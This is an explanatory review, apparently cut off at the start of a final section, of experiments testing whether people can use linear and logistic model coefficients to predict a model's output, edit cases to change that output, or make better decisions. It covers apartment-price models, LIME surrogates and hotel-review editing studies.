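# Testing whether people can use model coefficients: prediction tasks and downstream decision tasks

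## Coefficients, and the tasks used to test whether people can use them

A linear model turns facts about a case, called features, into a single number. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called a coefficient or weight, and adds up the results. A linear model with a few features fits on an index card, which is the usual reason people call linear models interpretable and deep neural networks black boxes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the word.

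To test whether people can use a list of coefficients, researchers have asked them to predict the model's output, change a case so that the output changes, or judge something about the world with the model's help. A person can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a claim that people "understand" a model means little unless the reader knows which task was used to test them.

### A model with two coefficients

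Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran a series of experiments with a model of apartment prices, which they fitted to sales on New York's Upper West Side from 2013 to 2015. Its simplest version has two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The last number is the intercept, which is the same for every apartment. One apartment in the experiments had one bathroom and 750 square feet. The formula gives $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000, and the apartment sold for $849,000. Another had one bathroom and 1,240 square feet. The formula gives $1,330,000, but the apartment sold for $999,000. The model explains 82% of the variance in prices overall, so some predictions can still be far off.

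A coefficient is exactly how much the model's output changes when one feature increases by one unit and all the others stay fixed. The condition that the others stay fixed is easy to forget, and scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a page in the documentation of a machine-learning software library, opens with it. The $350,000 coefficient is what the formula adds for a second bathroom in the same 750 square feet. It differs from the market price gap between two-bathroom and one-bathroom apartments, which includes the value of extra floor space because apartments with more bathrooms tend to be larger.

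Coefficients also depend on which other features are in the model, so a reader can know every coefficient and still draw wrong conclusions about the things the model describes. In Lipton's example, flu vaccination can have a positive or negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The apartment experiments had a milder case, in which an eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative coefficient to account for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought some participants might have taken the minus sign for a mistake.

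For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay, the standard counterpart to the linear model is the logistic model. It computes the same kind of weighted sum, then converts it into a probability between 0 and 1 using the function 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). As Molnar explains in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, one more unit of a feature with coefficient b multiplies the odds (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") by e^b, instead of adding a fixed amount to the output. With b = 0.7, the odds roughly double, which raises a probability of 50% to about 67% but a probability of 90% only to about 95%. This arithmetic is much harder to do in one's head than the linear model's, even though the list of coefficients is no longer.

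### Three things to ask of a participant

In a **prediction task**, the participant says what the model will output for a given case. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, a participant who can see the coefficients needs two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction to reach $1,015,000. A participant who cannot see them has to extrapolate from whatever earlier outputs they remember. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this forward simulation and specify that the participant should reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". The apartment's actual sale price therefore doesn't affect the score. Knowledge of New York property doesn't help either, and could hurt if it leads the participant to give a sensible price instead of the model's.

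In an **editing task**, the participant changes a case so that the model's output changes. For example, the participant might be asked what would raise the model's valuation of the 750-square-foot apartment from $840,000 to $1,190,000. Adding a second bathroom would do it, and so would adding 350 square feet. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this counterfactual simulation. In one respect, it is easier than the prediction task, because the intercept cancels out and a participant who remembers a single coefficient can often find an answer.

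People do this outside the laboratory too. Lipton describes borrowers who improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to a credit score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This can raise their score without making them any better able to repay a loan. They have learned something true and useful about the model without learning anything about creditworthiness.

In a **decision task**, the participant uses the model's help to make a judgment or choice about the world, and the experimenter scores it against the true outcome, such as the price an apartment sold for. The participant can normally see the model's output and doesn't have to calculate it. The difficult part is deciding how far to trust it in each case. Editing tasks and decision tasks are both **downstream tasks**, meaning that participants use their understanding of the model to achieve something else.

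An experimenter can test how seeing the coefficients affects performance on any of these tasks by randomly assigning participants to a **clear model**, whose coefficients are visible, or a **black-box model**, which is the same model with only its inputs and output visible. If both groups see the same cases and outputs, a difference in their average performance beyond what chance would produce must come from how the model was displayed.

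The tasks also differ in where they direct people's attention. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that a prediction task forces participants to study the model and its explanation, because the question is about the model, while participants in a decision task can ignore both. The paper cites evidence from cognitive science that people limit the effort they put into thinking, even in medical diagnosis. If that is right, a good score on a prediction task shows what people can do with coefficients when they have to look at them, but not whether they would choose to look.

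### Three measures of error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues combined a prediction task and a decision task in one sitting. For each apartment, participants first guessed the model's output, then saw the real output, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. That yields four numbers:

- m, the model's output
- u_m, the participant's guess of the model's output
- u_a, the participant's own final estimate of the price
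- a, the true price

Three distances between them serve as measures:

- **Simulation error**, |m − u_m|, is the distance between the model's output and the participant's guess of it. It scores the prediction task.
- **Deviation**, |m − u_a|, is the distance between the model's output and the participant's own estimate of the price. It shows how closely the participant followed the model.
- **Decision error**, |a − u_a|, is the distance between the true price and the participant's own estimate. It scores the decision task.

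The paper's own term for |a − u_a| is "prediction error", which is unfortunate, since a prediction task measures something else.

Deviation is neither good nor bad in itself. Staying close to the model pays off when the model is close to the truth, and costs the participant when it is not. The three distances among m, a and u_a obey the ordinary triangle inequality:

| |a − m| − |m − u_a| | ≤ |a − u_a| ≤ |a − m| + |m − u_a|

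The decision error is at most the sum of the model's error and the participant's deviation from the model, and at least the absolute difference between them. A participant who copies the model exactly has a deviation of zero and makes the same error as the model. The guess u_m does not appear in this inequality, so arithmetic alone does not link simulation error to decision error. If being good at simulating the model makes people better at judging prices, it must be because understanding the model changes how far, and in which direction, they deviate from its output.

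An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms in 710 square feet. The formula adds the full $350,000 for each bathroom and predicts a price of m = $1.5 million. Buyers have little use for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, so the apartment sells for a = $1.0 million. The first participant uses the coefficients to work out the model's output exactly, then lowers it slightly to give a price of $1.4 million. The second participant assumes that any model would mark down such an odd layout, guesses $1.1 million for its output, and gives the same figure as the price even after seeing the real output.

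| Invented example (m = $1.5m, a = $1.0m) | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's output | $1.5m | $1.1m |
| Own estimate of the price | $1.4m | $1.1m |
| Simulation error | $0 | $0.4m |
| Deviation | $0.1m | $0.4m |
| Decision error | $0.4m | $0.1m |

The first participant understands the model perfectly and the second hardly at all when measured by simulation error, but the second is four times as accurate when measured by decision error. Both scores are correct because the first measures error about the model and the second measures error about the apartment.

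The ranking on decision error depends on the apartment's true price. If the apartment sold for $1.5 million instead and all the answers stayed the same, the first participant would also have the smaller decision error, $0.1 million against $0.4 million. The ranking switches at $1.25 million, halfway between the two estimates. Above that price the first participant does better on both measures, and below it each participant does better on one. An experimenter's choice of apartments therefore partly determines whether the two measures agree.

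A prediction task can be scored by how far off each guess is or by the number of correct answers. There is no set protocol for such tasks, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). That survey-based study asked multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. The choice of score can matter. In a market of million-dollar apartments, a guess that is $10,000 off is wrong if only exact answers count, but nearly perfect if the score is based on distance.

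### Where the prediction task came from

The idea behind the prediction task is older than most of the experiments and began as a definition. Lipton tried to distinguish the different things people meant by a transparent model. He called one of them simulatability, meaning that a person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and, "in reasonable time", step through every calculation that leads to the output. This can be tested by giving people the inputs and the parameters and checking whether they arrive at the output.

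The definition does not automatically favor linear models. Lipton distinguished a model's total size from the amount of computation it needs for one case. A decision tree can be large yet need little computation for one case, because each case follows only one path from the root to a leaf. A linear model uses every coefficient for every case, so the work grows with the number of coefficients. A person can manage two features, would find eight tedious, and would not work through several hundred. Lipton concluded that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that one with enough features could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

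He also conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thought human limits keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. That still leaves experimenters a lot of latitude. Most adults could presumably simulate the eight-feature apartment model with a calculator and an hour, but very few could do it in ten seconds without a calculator. Experimenters testing simulatability therefore have to decide how much time and help counts as reasonable, and their results depend partly on that decision.

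Lipton's second notion, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. This is closer to what people have in mind when they read a coefficient as the strength of an association. It also rules out models with obscure features, even if they have only a few. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability* tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval, which resembles an editing task more than a prediction task.

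Doshi-Velez and Kim then placed the prediction task in a wider scheme that sorts evaluations of interpretability into three levels. These range from the most specific evaluations, which take the most resources, to the most general, which take the fewest.

**Application-grounded evaluation** is Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for testing a system with real users on real tasks. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter has doctors diagnose patients with it and measures whether they do better. A shortened version of the task still counts if domain experts perform it. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard human explanations as an important baseline, which in this example means how much it helps a doctor to hear another person's reasoning.

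**Human-grounded evaluation** tests lay people on simplified tasks. The experiment keeps only what the experimenter considers essential to the application, which makes participants cheaper and easier to find. The prediction and editing tasks belong to this level, as does a third format in which participants see two explanations and pick the better one.

**Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. The researcher optimizes a formal property, such as the number of non-zero coefficients, as a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once someone has shown that the class of model is interpretable, for instance in experiments with people.

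The cheaper levels of evaluation depend on the more expensive ones for their validity. A short list of coefficients is good evidence of interpretability only if people handle short lists better, and handling them better in a prediction task matters for doctors only if it carries over to diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and Kim treated this as unsettled, listing among their open problems which factors matter in designing a simple task that keeps the essence of the real one. The prediction task therefore entered the literature as a possible substitute for real use whose validity had not yet been established.

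The levels do not correspond exactly to the tasks. The apartment experiments asked people recruited online to estimate real sale prices, which is a decision task performed by lay people. Buçinca and colleagues still place their own decision task on the first level, because the participants were the kind of people the system was for, whether or not they were experts. The term "proxy task" can also cause confusion, because Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for evaluations without people, whereas Buçinca and colleagues use it for the prediction task, which people perform.

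### How often anyone runs the test

Most papers on explanation methods report no test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of these had wording in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had run some form of human study. Those 128 make up 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

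The figure is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any paper that mentions its human study only in the body. It also required a word like "user" or "human" just before a word like "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". The common phrase "user study" alone does not match that pattern, nor does the abstract of the apartment experiments, which had 3,800 participants. The search also excluded workshop papers and reviews. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five evaluated a method with users. Those conferences may not be typical of the field, and the two surveys counted differently. Still, one in five seems a better guide to the better-known work than one in 140, and even at that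 rate a large majority of papers have no evidence from users.

Among the 109 papers that used the language of human evaluation but ran no human study, some claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. People make the same argument for publishing a list of coefficients. Other papers compared their output with labels people had supplied earlier, which tests agreement with those labels but not whether anyone can follow the explanation.

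The 128 papers that involved people vary widely in quality. Thirteen did not report how many participants they had, and some relied on only two or three domain experts. Many recruited college students to test systems meant for pilots, doctors or security analysts. Suh and colleagues also found that many evaluations amounted to asking participants, yes or no, whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Participants can answer either question without predicting an output, editing a case or making a decision.

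## Experiments in which people predict the model's output

To predict a logistic model's output, a person has to convert the weighted sum into a probability, which a linear model does not require. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI practitioners could do this conversion and found that they mostly could not.

### Why a logistic coefficient is hard to use

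The paper's motivating example has two people, Alice and Bob, whose risk of some bad outcome a logistic model puts at 0.10 and 0.25. Anyone at 0.5 or above counts as high-risk. Both want to know what happens if a feature with a coefficient of 1.61 goes up by one unit. Since e^1.61 is about 5, the increase multiplies the odds by 5. To get an answer in terms of risk, they have to convert their risk into odds, multiply, and convert back:

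| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before the change | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds, risk / (1 − risk) | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Odds × 5 | 0.556 | 1.667 |
| Risk after the change, odds / (1 + odds) | 0.36 | 0.625 |

The same coefficient, 1.61, adds about 0.26 to Alice's risk and 0.375 to Bob's, and only Bob becomes high-risk, so neither of them could have worked out the change in their risk from the coefficient alone.

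Dervovic and colleagues propose a linearised model as a remedy. They replace the S-shaped curve that converts the sum into a probability with three straight pieces: a flat line at 0, a sloping line, and a flat line at 1. The slope that fits the S-curve best, measured by squared error, gives this formula:

output = 1/2 + (weighted sum) / 5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

Each coefficient divided by 5.2 is then a change in probability, and it is the same change for everyone whose output stays between the cut-offs. For Alice and Bob it is 1.61 / 5.2 ≈ 0.31. The paper adds this to their original risks and gets 0.41 and 0.56, so Bob still becomes high-risk and Alice does not. (Strictly, the linearised model would start them at about 0.08 and 0.29 and take them to 0.39 and 0.60.)

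The simpler formula's drawbacks are mostly at the extremes. On public credit and bankruptcy data, linearising hardly affected how well the models ranked risky cases above safe ones. But it turns any predicted risk below 7% into zero and any above 93% into 100%. With some of the more flexible models in the paper, this happened to roughly 80% of the predictions on data from the lender Lending Club. That would be a serious problem for anyone who needs to distinguish a 97% risk from a 99.99% risk.

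### Testing AI practitioners on direction and magnitude

To see whether the linearised coefficients were easier to use, Dervovic and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JPMorgan Chase, to take a survey. Of the 46 who responded, 36 completed the training and answered enough questions for the analysis. They saw six scenarios, each with a small logistic model and its linearised version side by side. Both models had an intercept and two coefficients, and participants could see both models' outputs for one case. The experimenters then changed one feature and asked whether each model's output would go up or down, and by roughly how much. The options for the second question were 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know". This counts as a prediction task because the participants did not choose the change.

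One scenario raised a feature by 3.455. Its coefficient in the linearised model was 0.058, so the output rose by 0.058 × 3.455 ≈ 0.20. Its coefficient in the logistic model was 0.301, so the same change raised the weighted sum from about −2.34 to −1.30 and the output from 0.088 to about 0.21, a rise of 0.13. The nearest option was 0.1. Participants can work out the linearised answer with one multiplication, but for the logistic answer they need to know the formula, reconstruct the sum and evaluate an exponential.

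Participants did far better with the linearised model on questions about magnitude. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points. Most answers about the linearised model were correct, whereas the most common answer about the logistic model was "don't know" and only a few were correct. The gap was much smaller on questions about direction, between 3 and 16 points. Participants could answer those from the sign of the coefficient, which was the same in both models, so it is not obvious why there was a gap.

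Dervovic and colleagues conclude that even skilled people cannot reliably reproduce the output of a small logistic model with three numbers in front of them. But the survey never told participants what kind of models they were looking at, so even an expert who knew the logistic formula had to guess that it applied. In the training examples, raising a feature from 0 to 1 took the linearised output from 0.500 to 0.616 when the coefficient was 0.116, so it was easy to spot that the output rose by the coefficient. The logistic output went from 0.500 to 0.647 with a coefficient of 0.605, which suggests no rule unless one already has the formula in mind. The instructions also encouraged participants to use their intuition, though they allowed calculators. The study is good evidence about what happens when someone publishes logistic coefficients without a label, but weaker evidence about practitioners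 who know that they have a logistic model and have time to work through it.

### Following a worksheet

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave people a worksheet so that they didn't need to know any formula. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had made a full effort. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic model and a small neural network. The features were named with letters so that general knowledge wouldn't help.

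The logistic worksheet listed up to five features with their coefficients and a blank beside each. Participants multiplied each feature's value by its coefficient, added up the products and the intercept, and then computed 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)). The worksheet included a suggestion to type this formula into Google. A result above 0.5 meant "yes". The formula was unnecessary, because its result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. The neural network's worksheet repeated the same layout for every unit, and the tree was presented as a flow chart.

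Participants then saw the same case with one feature changed and gave the model's new answer. For the logistic model and the network, participants could still see their earlier calculations on screen but had no blanks for redoing them. Slack and colleagues chose the cases so that half the correct answers were "yes" and half the changes flipped the answer. Someone guessing at random would therefore have a 50% chance of getting either question right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

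| Correct answers out of 930 | Original case | Changed case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic model | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The paper counts a model as locally interpretable if people beat chance on both questions. The tree and the logistic model meet this standard, but the neural network does not, because people's 54% accuracy on the changed case is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

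However, participants can beat chance as a group even if most of them are guessing. Suppose that some could work the logistic model and everyone else guessed at random. A score of 64% would then mean that only about 27% could work it, since 27% plus half of the remaining 73% comes to 64%. If that 27% also got the changed case right and the rest guessed again, about 46% would answer both questions correctly, which is what happened. The real participants surely varied more than this, and some who made arithmetic mistakes will still have got a total with the correct sign. Still, the figures suggest that most people could not reliably work out a yes-or-no answer from at most five coefficients, even with every step laid out for them.

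Slack and colleagues also tried to predict how hard a model is to simulate by counting the operations a computer performs to produce its output. In one of their trees, a case on a short path took 17 operations and a case on a long path took 32. The count for a logistic model depends only on its number of features. Participants took longer as operations increased for all three kinds of model, and some needed over half an hour for a neural network. According to the abstract, accuracy also fell as operations increased, but in the results section the decline is clear only for trees. The logistic models covered a narrow range of counts, partly because the researchers dropped a planned ten-feature dataset when pilot participants took too long, so we can't determine from this experiment how many coefficients make a model too hard to simulate.

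A model's layout also affects how well people predict its output, separately from the amount of calculation. In an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, 51 non-experts predicted outputs from decision tables, trees and written rules, and did best with the tables (summarized in Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, 2022, *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*).

### Coefficients against curves

A generalized additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a coefficient, then adds up the heights of the curves. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) found that the easier form for people, coefficients or curves, depends on whether they have to remember the model or use it.

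The COGAM method measures cognitive load, the mental effort a display requires, by counting "visual chunks". A curve has one more chunk than it has turning points, and a straight line or a bar counts as a single chunk with its own weighting. The weightings come from a study that timed 305 people reading 27 different displays. A straight-line graph added more reading time than a bar showing the same coefficient. COGAM uses this measure to build hybrid models, which keep curves for the few features that need them and show plain coefficients for the rest.

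The main experiment compared three models of Boston house prices: a sparse linear model (one that keeps only the most important features), a COGAM hybrid and a full additive model. Between 120 and 131 people saw each model. All of them had passed a chart-reading test, which had 398 passes out of 1,858 attempts. Participants studied the charts, then reproduced the curves and coefficients for up to four features from memory. With the charts visible again, they answered questions such as how much the price would change if a given feature went from one value to another.

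People read the sparse linear model and the hybrid faster than the full additive model and recalled them better. But when they could see the charts again, their answers were most accurate for the full additive model, less accurate for the hybrid, and least accurate for the sparse linear model.

The arithmetic is a likely reason. Participants can read two heights off a curve and subtract, but to use a coefficient they have to work out the change in the feature and multiply. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and another found the negative values confusing. But arithmetic may not explain the whole gap. Abdul and colleagues use these answers to measure how well people's beliefs match the predictor or the real prices, and a sparse linear model describes both more crudely. If they scored the answers against something more accurate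 than the chart, a participant who used the coefficients perfectly would still have lost points.

### Coefficients that describe another model

In the experiments so far, people saw the coefficients of the model they were predicting. Nobody can work through the calculation of a large neural network, so researchers often show the coefficients of a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. The best-known method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs for inputs similar to one case. The linear model's coefficients indicate which features pushed the output up or down in that case.

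*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether LIME and four other kinds of explanation help people predict a neural network's output. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests and 2,166 answers in total.

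In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases without looking back. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test (Hase and Bansal's term), participants saw a case and the network's output, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case. They did this once without an explanation of the original case and once with it. Because the experimenters made the alterations, this report counts both tests as prediction tasks.

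LIME raised people's accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. On the film reviews, accuracy rose by 1 point from a baseline of 63%, with a margin of nearly 10 points. The other four methods produced no clear improvement on either kind of data when the two tests were pooled.

The tabular result is encouraging for coefficients but fragile. It is the only significant result among ten comparisons of method and data type, and its p-value of 0.014 would not be significant after a standard correction for ten tests. Participants also saw the learning examples and test cases twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gain. However, practice should have helped the other groups too, and one of them improved by less than half a point. The margins of error are also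 wide enough that the study, given its size, could have missed a useful effect on text.

Some of the failures on text had little to do with how people read coefficients, because LIME's surrogate did not capture what the network was responding to. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated a version with three words changed as negative. The surrogate gave the original sentence a baseline score of 0.91 and no word a weight above 0.04, so a participant who read every coefficient correctly would have expected the output to stay positive.

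People's own sense of how well they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and found no evidence that people did better on questions where they had rated the explanation more highly. Most of the JPMorgan practitioners said that neither model was easier to use, even though they did much better with one of them.

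### Reasons scores understate understanding

A participant may know which features matter, and in which direction, and still fail to produce the right number. The JPMorgan study comes closest to showing this directly, because the same people answered questions about both the size and the direction of the same coefficients' effects. With the logistic model, they had far more trouble with size than with direction. A test of size alone would have missed what they knew about direction. In COGAM, too, the people who best remembered their model gave the least accurate answers when they had to calculate with it. None of these experiments gave calculators to a randomly chosen subset of participants. Doing so would show how much of the failure comes from arithmetic and how much from not knowing what to calculate.

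Memory is another obstacle. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned once they could no longer see the examples. One participant in the COGAM experiment found the charts easy while looking at them but felt "really disadvantaged" afterwards. When participants only had to match features to charts, they got about 3.2 out of 4 right on average, whichever model they had studied.

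People who use a model at work can usually look at it again, and they have longer to learn it than participants in an experiment. *Incremental XAI* (2024), which introduces a sparse linear explanation in stages, reports that participants could learn and recall it well, but notes that the learning time was brief and that most real learning involves more repetition. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a comparison of two explanation formats, includes a model of the user in which a weight becomes easier to recall each time the person reads or recalls it. If that is right, a test after sixteen examples is weak evidence of how well a loan officer could use a model she has worked with for more than a year. None of these experiments followed people for that long.

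Yes-or-no scoring creates a different problem for cases near the threshold. Imagine a participant whose estimates are always 0.05 too low. If the model's output is 0.90, she estimates 0.85 and correctly answers "yes". If it is 0.52, she estimates 0.47 and incorrectly answers "no". Her understanding is the same both times, so her score depends on how many cases near the threshold the experimenter included.

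None of these studies reports accuracy by distance from the threshold, so the size of this effect is unknown. But two of them probably included more cases near the threshold than ordinary use would. Slack and colleagues changed one feature in small steps and made sure that half the changes flipped the answer, which requires cases near the threshold. Hase and Bansal balanced the forward test so that the network was wrong in half the cases, although its overall error rate was only 17% on the tabular data and 19% on the reviews. This matters because classifiers tend to make most of their mistakes when their output is close to 0.5.

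### Reasons scores overstate understanding

If the coefficients stay on screen and the task is simple arithmetic, a participant can get the right answer by following instructions, without understanding the model. The clear version of the two-feature apartment model allows this, and so does the linearised model in the JPMorgan survey, where one multiplication was enough. The best evidence that this matters comes from Slack and colleagues' test with a neural network. With a worksheet, people predicted the network's output more often than chance, but when one input changed and they had no space to redo the calculation, they did no better than guessing. Their earlier success therefore may not show that they understood the network. Performance didn't drop in this way for the logistic model, so the worksheet may not have inflated people's scores there. Participants in that study never had to say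 which feature mattered most, which would have been a more direct check of understanding.

Scores also mean little if the explanation reveals the answer, a problem researchers call answer leakage. It is a particular risk with surrogate models, because LIME's weights for a case add up to an estimate of the network's output for that case. Hase and Bansal's display printed the total. If participants saw a case's LIME explanation while predicting its output, they could copy the total. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and testing. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids the problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others.

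*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) suggests how strong the leak can be. It describes a program trained, in place of a person, to predict a model's outputs from cases paired with their LIME explanations. The program was right 94% of the time after 16 training examples and every time after 100. Without explanations, it was right 82% and 86% of the time. The paper compares these figures with the 82% that Hase and Bansal's participants reached with LIME on tabular data. The gap does not necessarily mean that people missed a lot of information, because the program received the explanation of the case it had to predict, while people in the forward test never did. No experiment described here gave people leaky and leak-free versions of the same test, so the size of the effect on human scores is unknown.

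Finally, a high score may come from guessing the model's more common answer, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what a participant would have scored by guessing. If a model says "no" to 80 applicants out of 100, a participant who always says "no" gets 80% without looking at the coefficients. Participants can also ignore the model and answer the question themselves. Hase and Bansal's tabular network was right about 83% of the time, so someone who knew every person's true income would match its output in 83% of ordinary cases while knowing nothing about the network. That is slightly more than participants achieved with LIME's help. In the balanced forward test, the same person would score 50%. None of these studies compared balanced and unbalanced versions, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on how people behave.

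## Experiments in which people change the model's output

Someone who knows only that a model treats the word "family" as a sign of a fake hotel review can use that fact to change the model's output, even if she can't predict the output for a new review. An editing task can measure this partial knowledge, which a prediction task mostly misses. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) recommends editing tasks for this reason. Its participants did both tasks, and seeing coefficients seemed to improve only their editing. Participants in *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a comparison of explanation formats, also did both tasks, but they did much worse at editing than at predicting. The two results are compatible, and both are less clear-cut than they look.

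### Rewriting hotel reviews

The models in Arora and colleagues' study classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right about 60% of the time and the models nearly 90%, so participants were unlikely to have strong ideas about what affects the models' predictions. The simpler model is a logistic model with one feature for each word. A feature's value is higher if the word appears often in the review and lower if the word is common in reviews generally. The other model is BERT, a neural network trained first on a large body of text and then on the reviews.

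The researchers recruited 173 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned them to seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the logistic model, one with coefficients and one without. The other five worked with BERT. Everyone went through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. A test review followed every two training reviews so that people did not have to remember what they had learned for long.

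For each review, participants first guessed whether the model would classify it as genuine or fake. They then saw the model's answer and its confidence, which is the probability it assigned to that answer. Finally, they had three minutes to edit the review to lower the confidence and, if possible, flip the answer. The confidence on screen updated a few seconds after each edit. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output for roughly 225 different texts.

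Participants were not allowed to change the review's description of the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff. Without this rule, they could have written a different review, which would be little evidence of whether they understood the model.

During training, the group with coefficients also saw highlights on the words with large coefficients while editing. The test reviews had no highlights but still showed the live confidence. No group saw highlights before guessing the model's answer, so nobody could infer the answer from them.

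### What coefficients changed for the logistic model

| Logistic model | Without coefficients | With coefficients | Estimated difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all 30 reviews | 53.1% | 54.5% | 2.3 (−2.1 to 6.7) |
| Confidence removed, training | 8.0 points | 21.3 points | 13.8 (7.6 to 19.9) |
| Confidence removed, test | 5.9 points | 8.9 points | 2.9 (−0.2 to 6.0) |
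| Answers flipped, training | 8.2% | 36.7% | 29.3 (16.5 to 42.1) |
| Answers flipped, test | 15.0% | 16.0% | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

The estimated differences come from a regression that accounts for different participants seeing different test reviews, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the averages.

The training gains are large, but they mostly show that people can follow highlights. If the screen marks "family" as a strong sign of a fake review, a participant can delete it, watch the confidence fall and move on to the next marked word. Arora and colleagues call this gain unsurprising. The test reviews had no highlights, so they are a better measure of what people learned.

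Arora and colleagues conclude that coefficients improved editing at test but not prediction. They report the test gain as 3.0 points of confidence, significant at the 0.05 level. But in their regression table the gain is 2.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, and is marked significant only at the 0.1 level. The 3.0 figure is the difference between the two averages. Combining the published intervals for those averages as if they were independent gives a range of about 0.6 to 5.4, which excludes zero, so the claim of significance at the 0.05 level may rest on that simpler comparison.

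The regression is the better guide because it accounts for which reviews people saw. However, each person contributed ten test reviews, and the paper describes no term for individual participants. Someone who edits well probably does so on most reviews, so ten reviews from one person are less informative than ten reviews from ten people. The interval may therefore be too narrow.

The evidence that coefficients did not help prediction is also weak. The interval includes gains of up to 6.7 points, which would raise accuracy from 53% to about 60%. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points, as a power calculation would have shown in advance. The prediction score also averages over all 30 reviews, including the first, when nobody had yet seen a highlight. If coefficients began to help only halfway through, the average would show half of the eventual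 benefit.

Most importantly, the researchers scored the two tasks on different scales. They marked each guess right or wrong, but gave an edit credit for every percentage point it took off the model's confidence. Lowering the confidence from 90% to 70% earned 20 points, while almost guessing the model's answer earned nothing. Arora and colleagues rightly see the finer scale as an advantage of editing tasks, but a prediction task can have one too if participants guess the model's confidence instead of its answer.

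The study also scores editing coarsely, by whether the answer flipped. On that score, coefficients improved editing in the test phase by 2.6 points, with an interval of −3.2 to 8.4. That is about as small and as uncertain as the 2.3-point gain in prediction. So for the logistic model, the contrast between the tasks largely disappears when both are scored yes or no.

Points of confidence are also a slightly odd unit, because the same change in a logistic model's weighted sum moves the probability more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Deleting a word that lowers the sum by 0.5 reduces the model's confidence by about 2 points if it started at 97%, but by about 12 if it started at 60%. This shouldn't favor either group, since both saw the same sets of reviews, but a few reviews near the threshold can strongly influence the average.

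It is also doubtful whether people were predicting the model at all. The logistic model is right on 87.8% of reviews. Someone who judged the reviews for herself with the usual 60% accuracy would agree with it on about 0.60 × 0.878 + 0.40 × 0.122 ≈ 58% of them, if her mistakes were unrelated to the model's. Both groups scored below that. To predict this model properly, people would have to add up the contributions of every word in a review, and twenty examples are very few from which to learn even the main contributions.

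### A word list for a neural network

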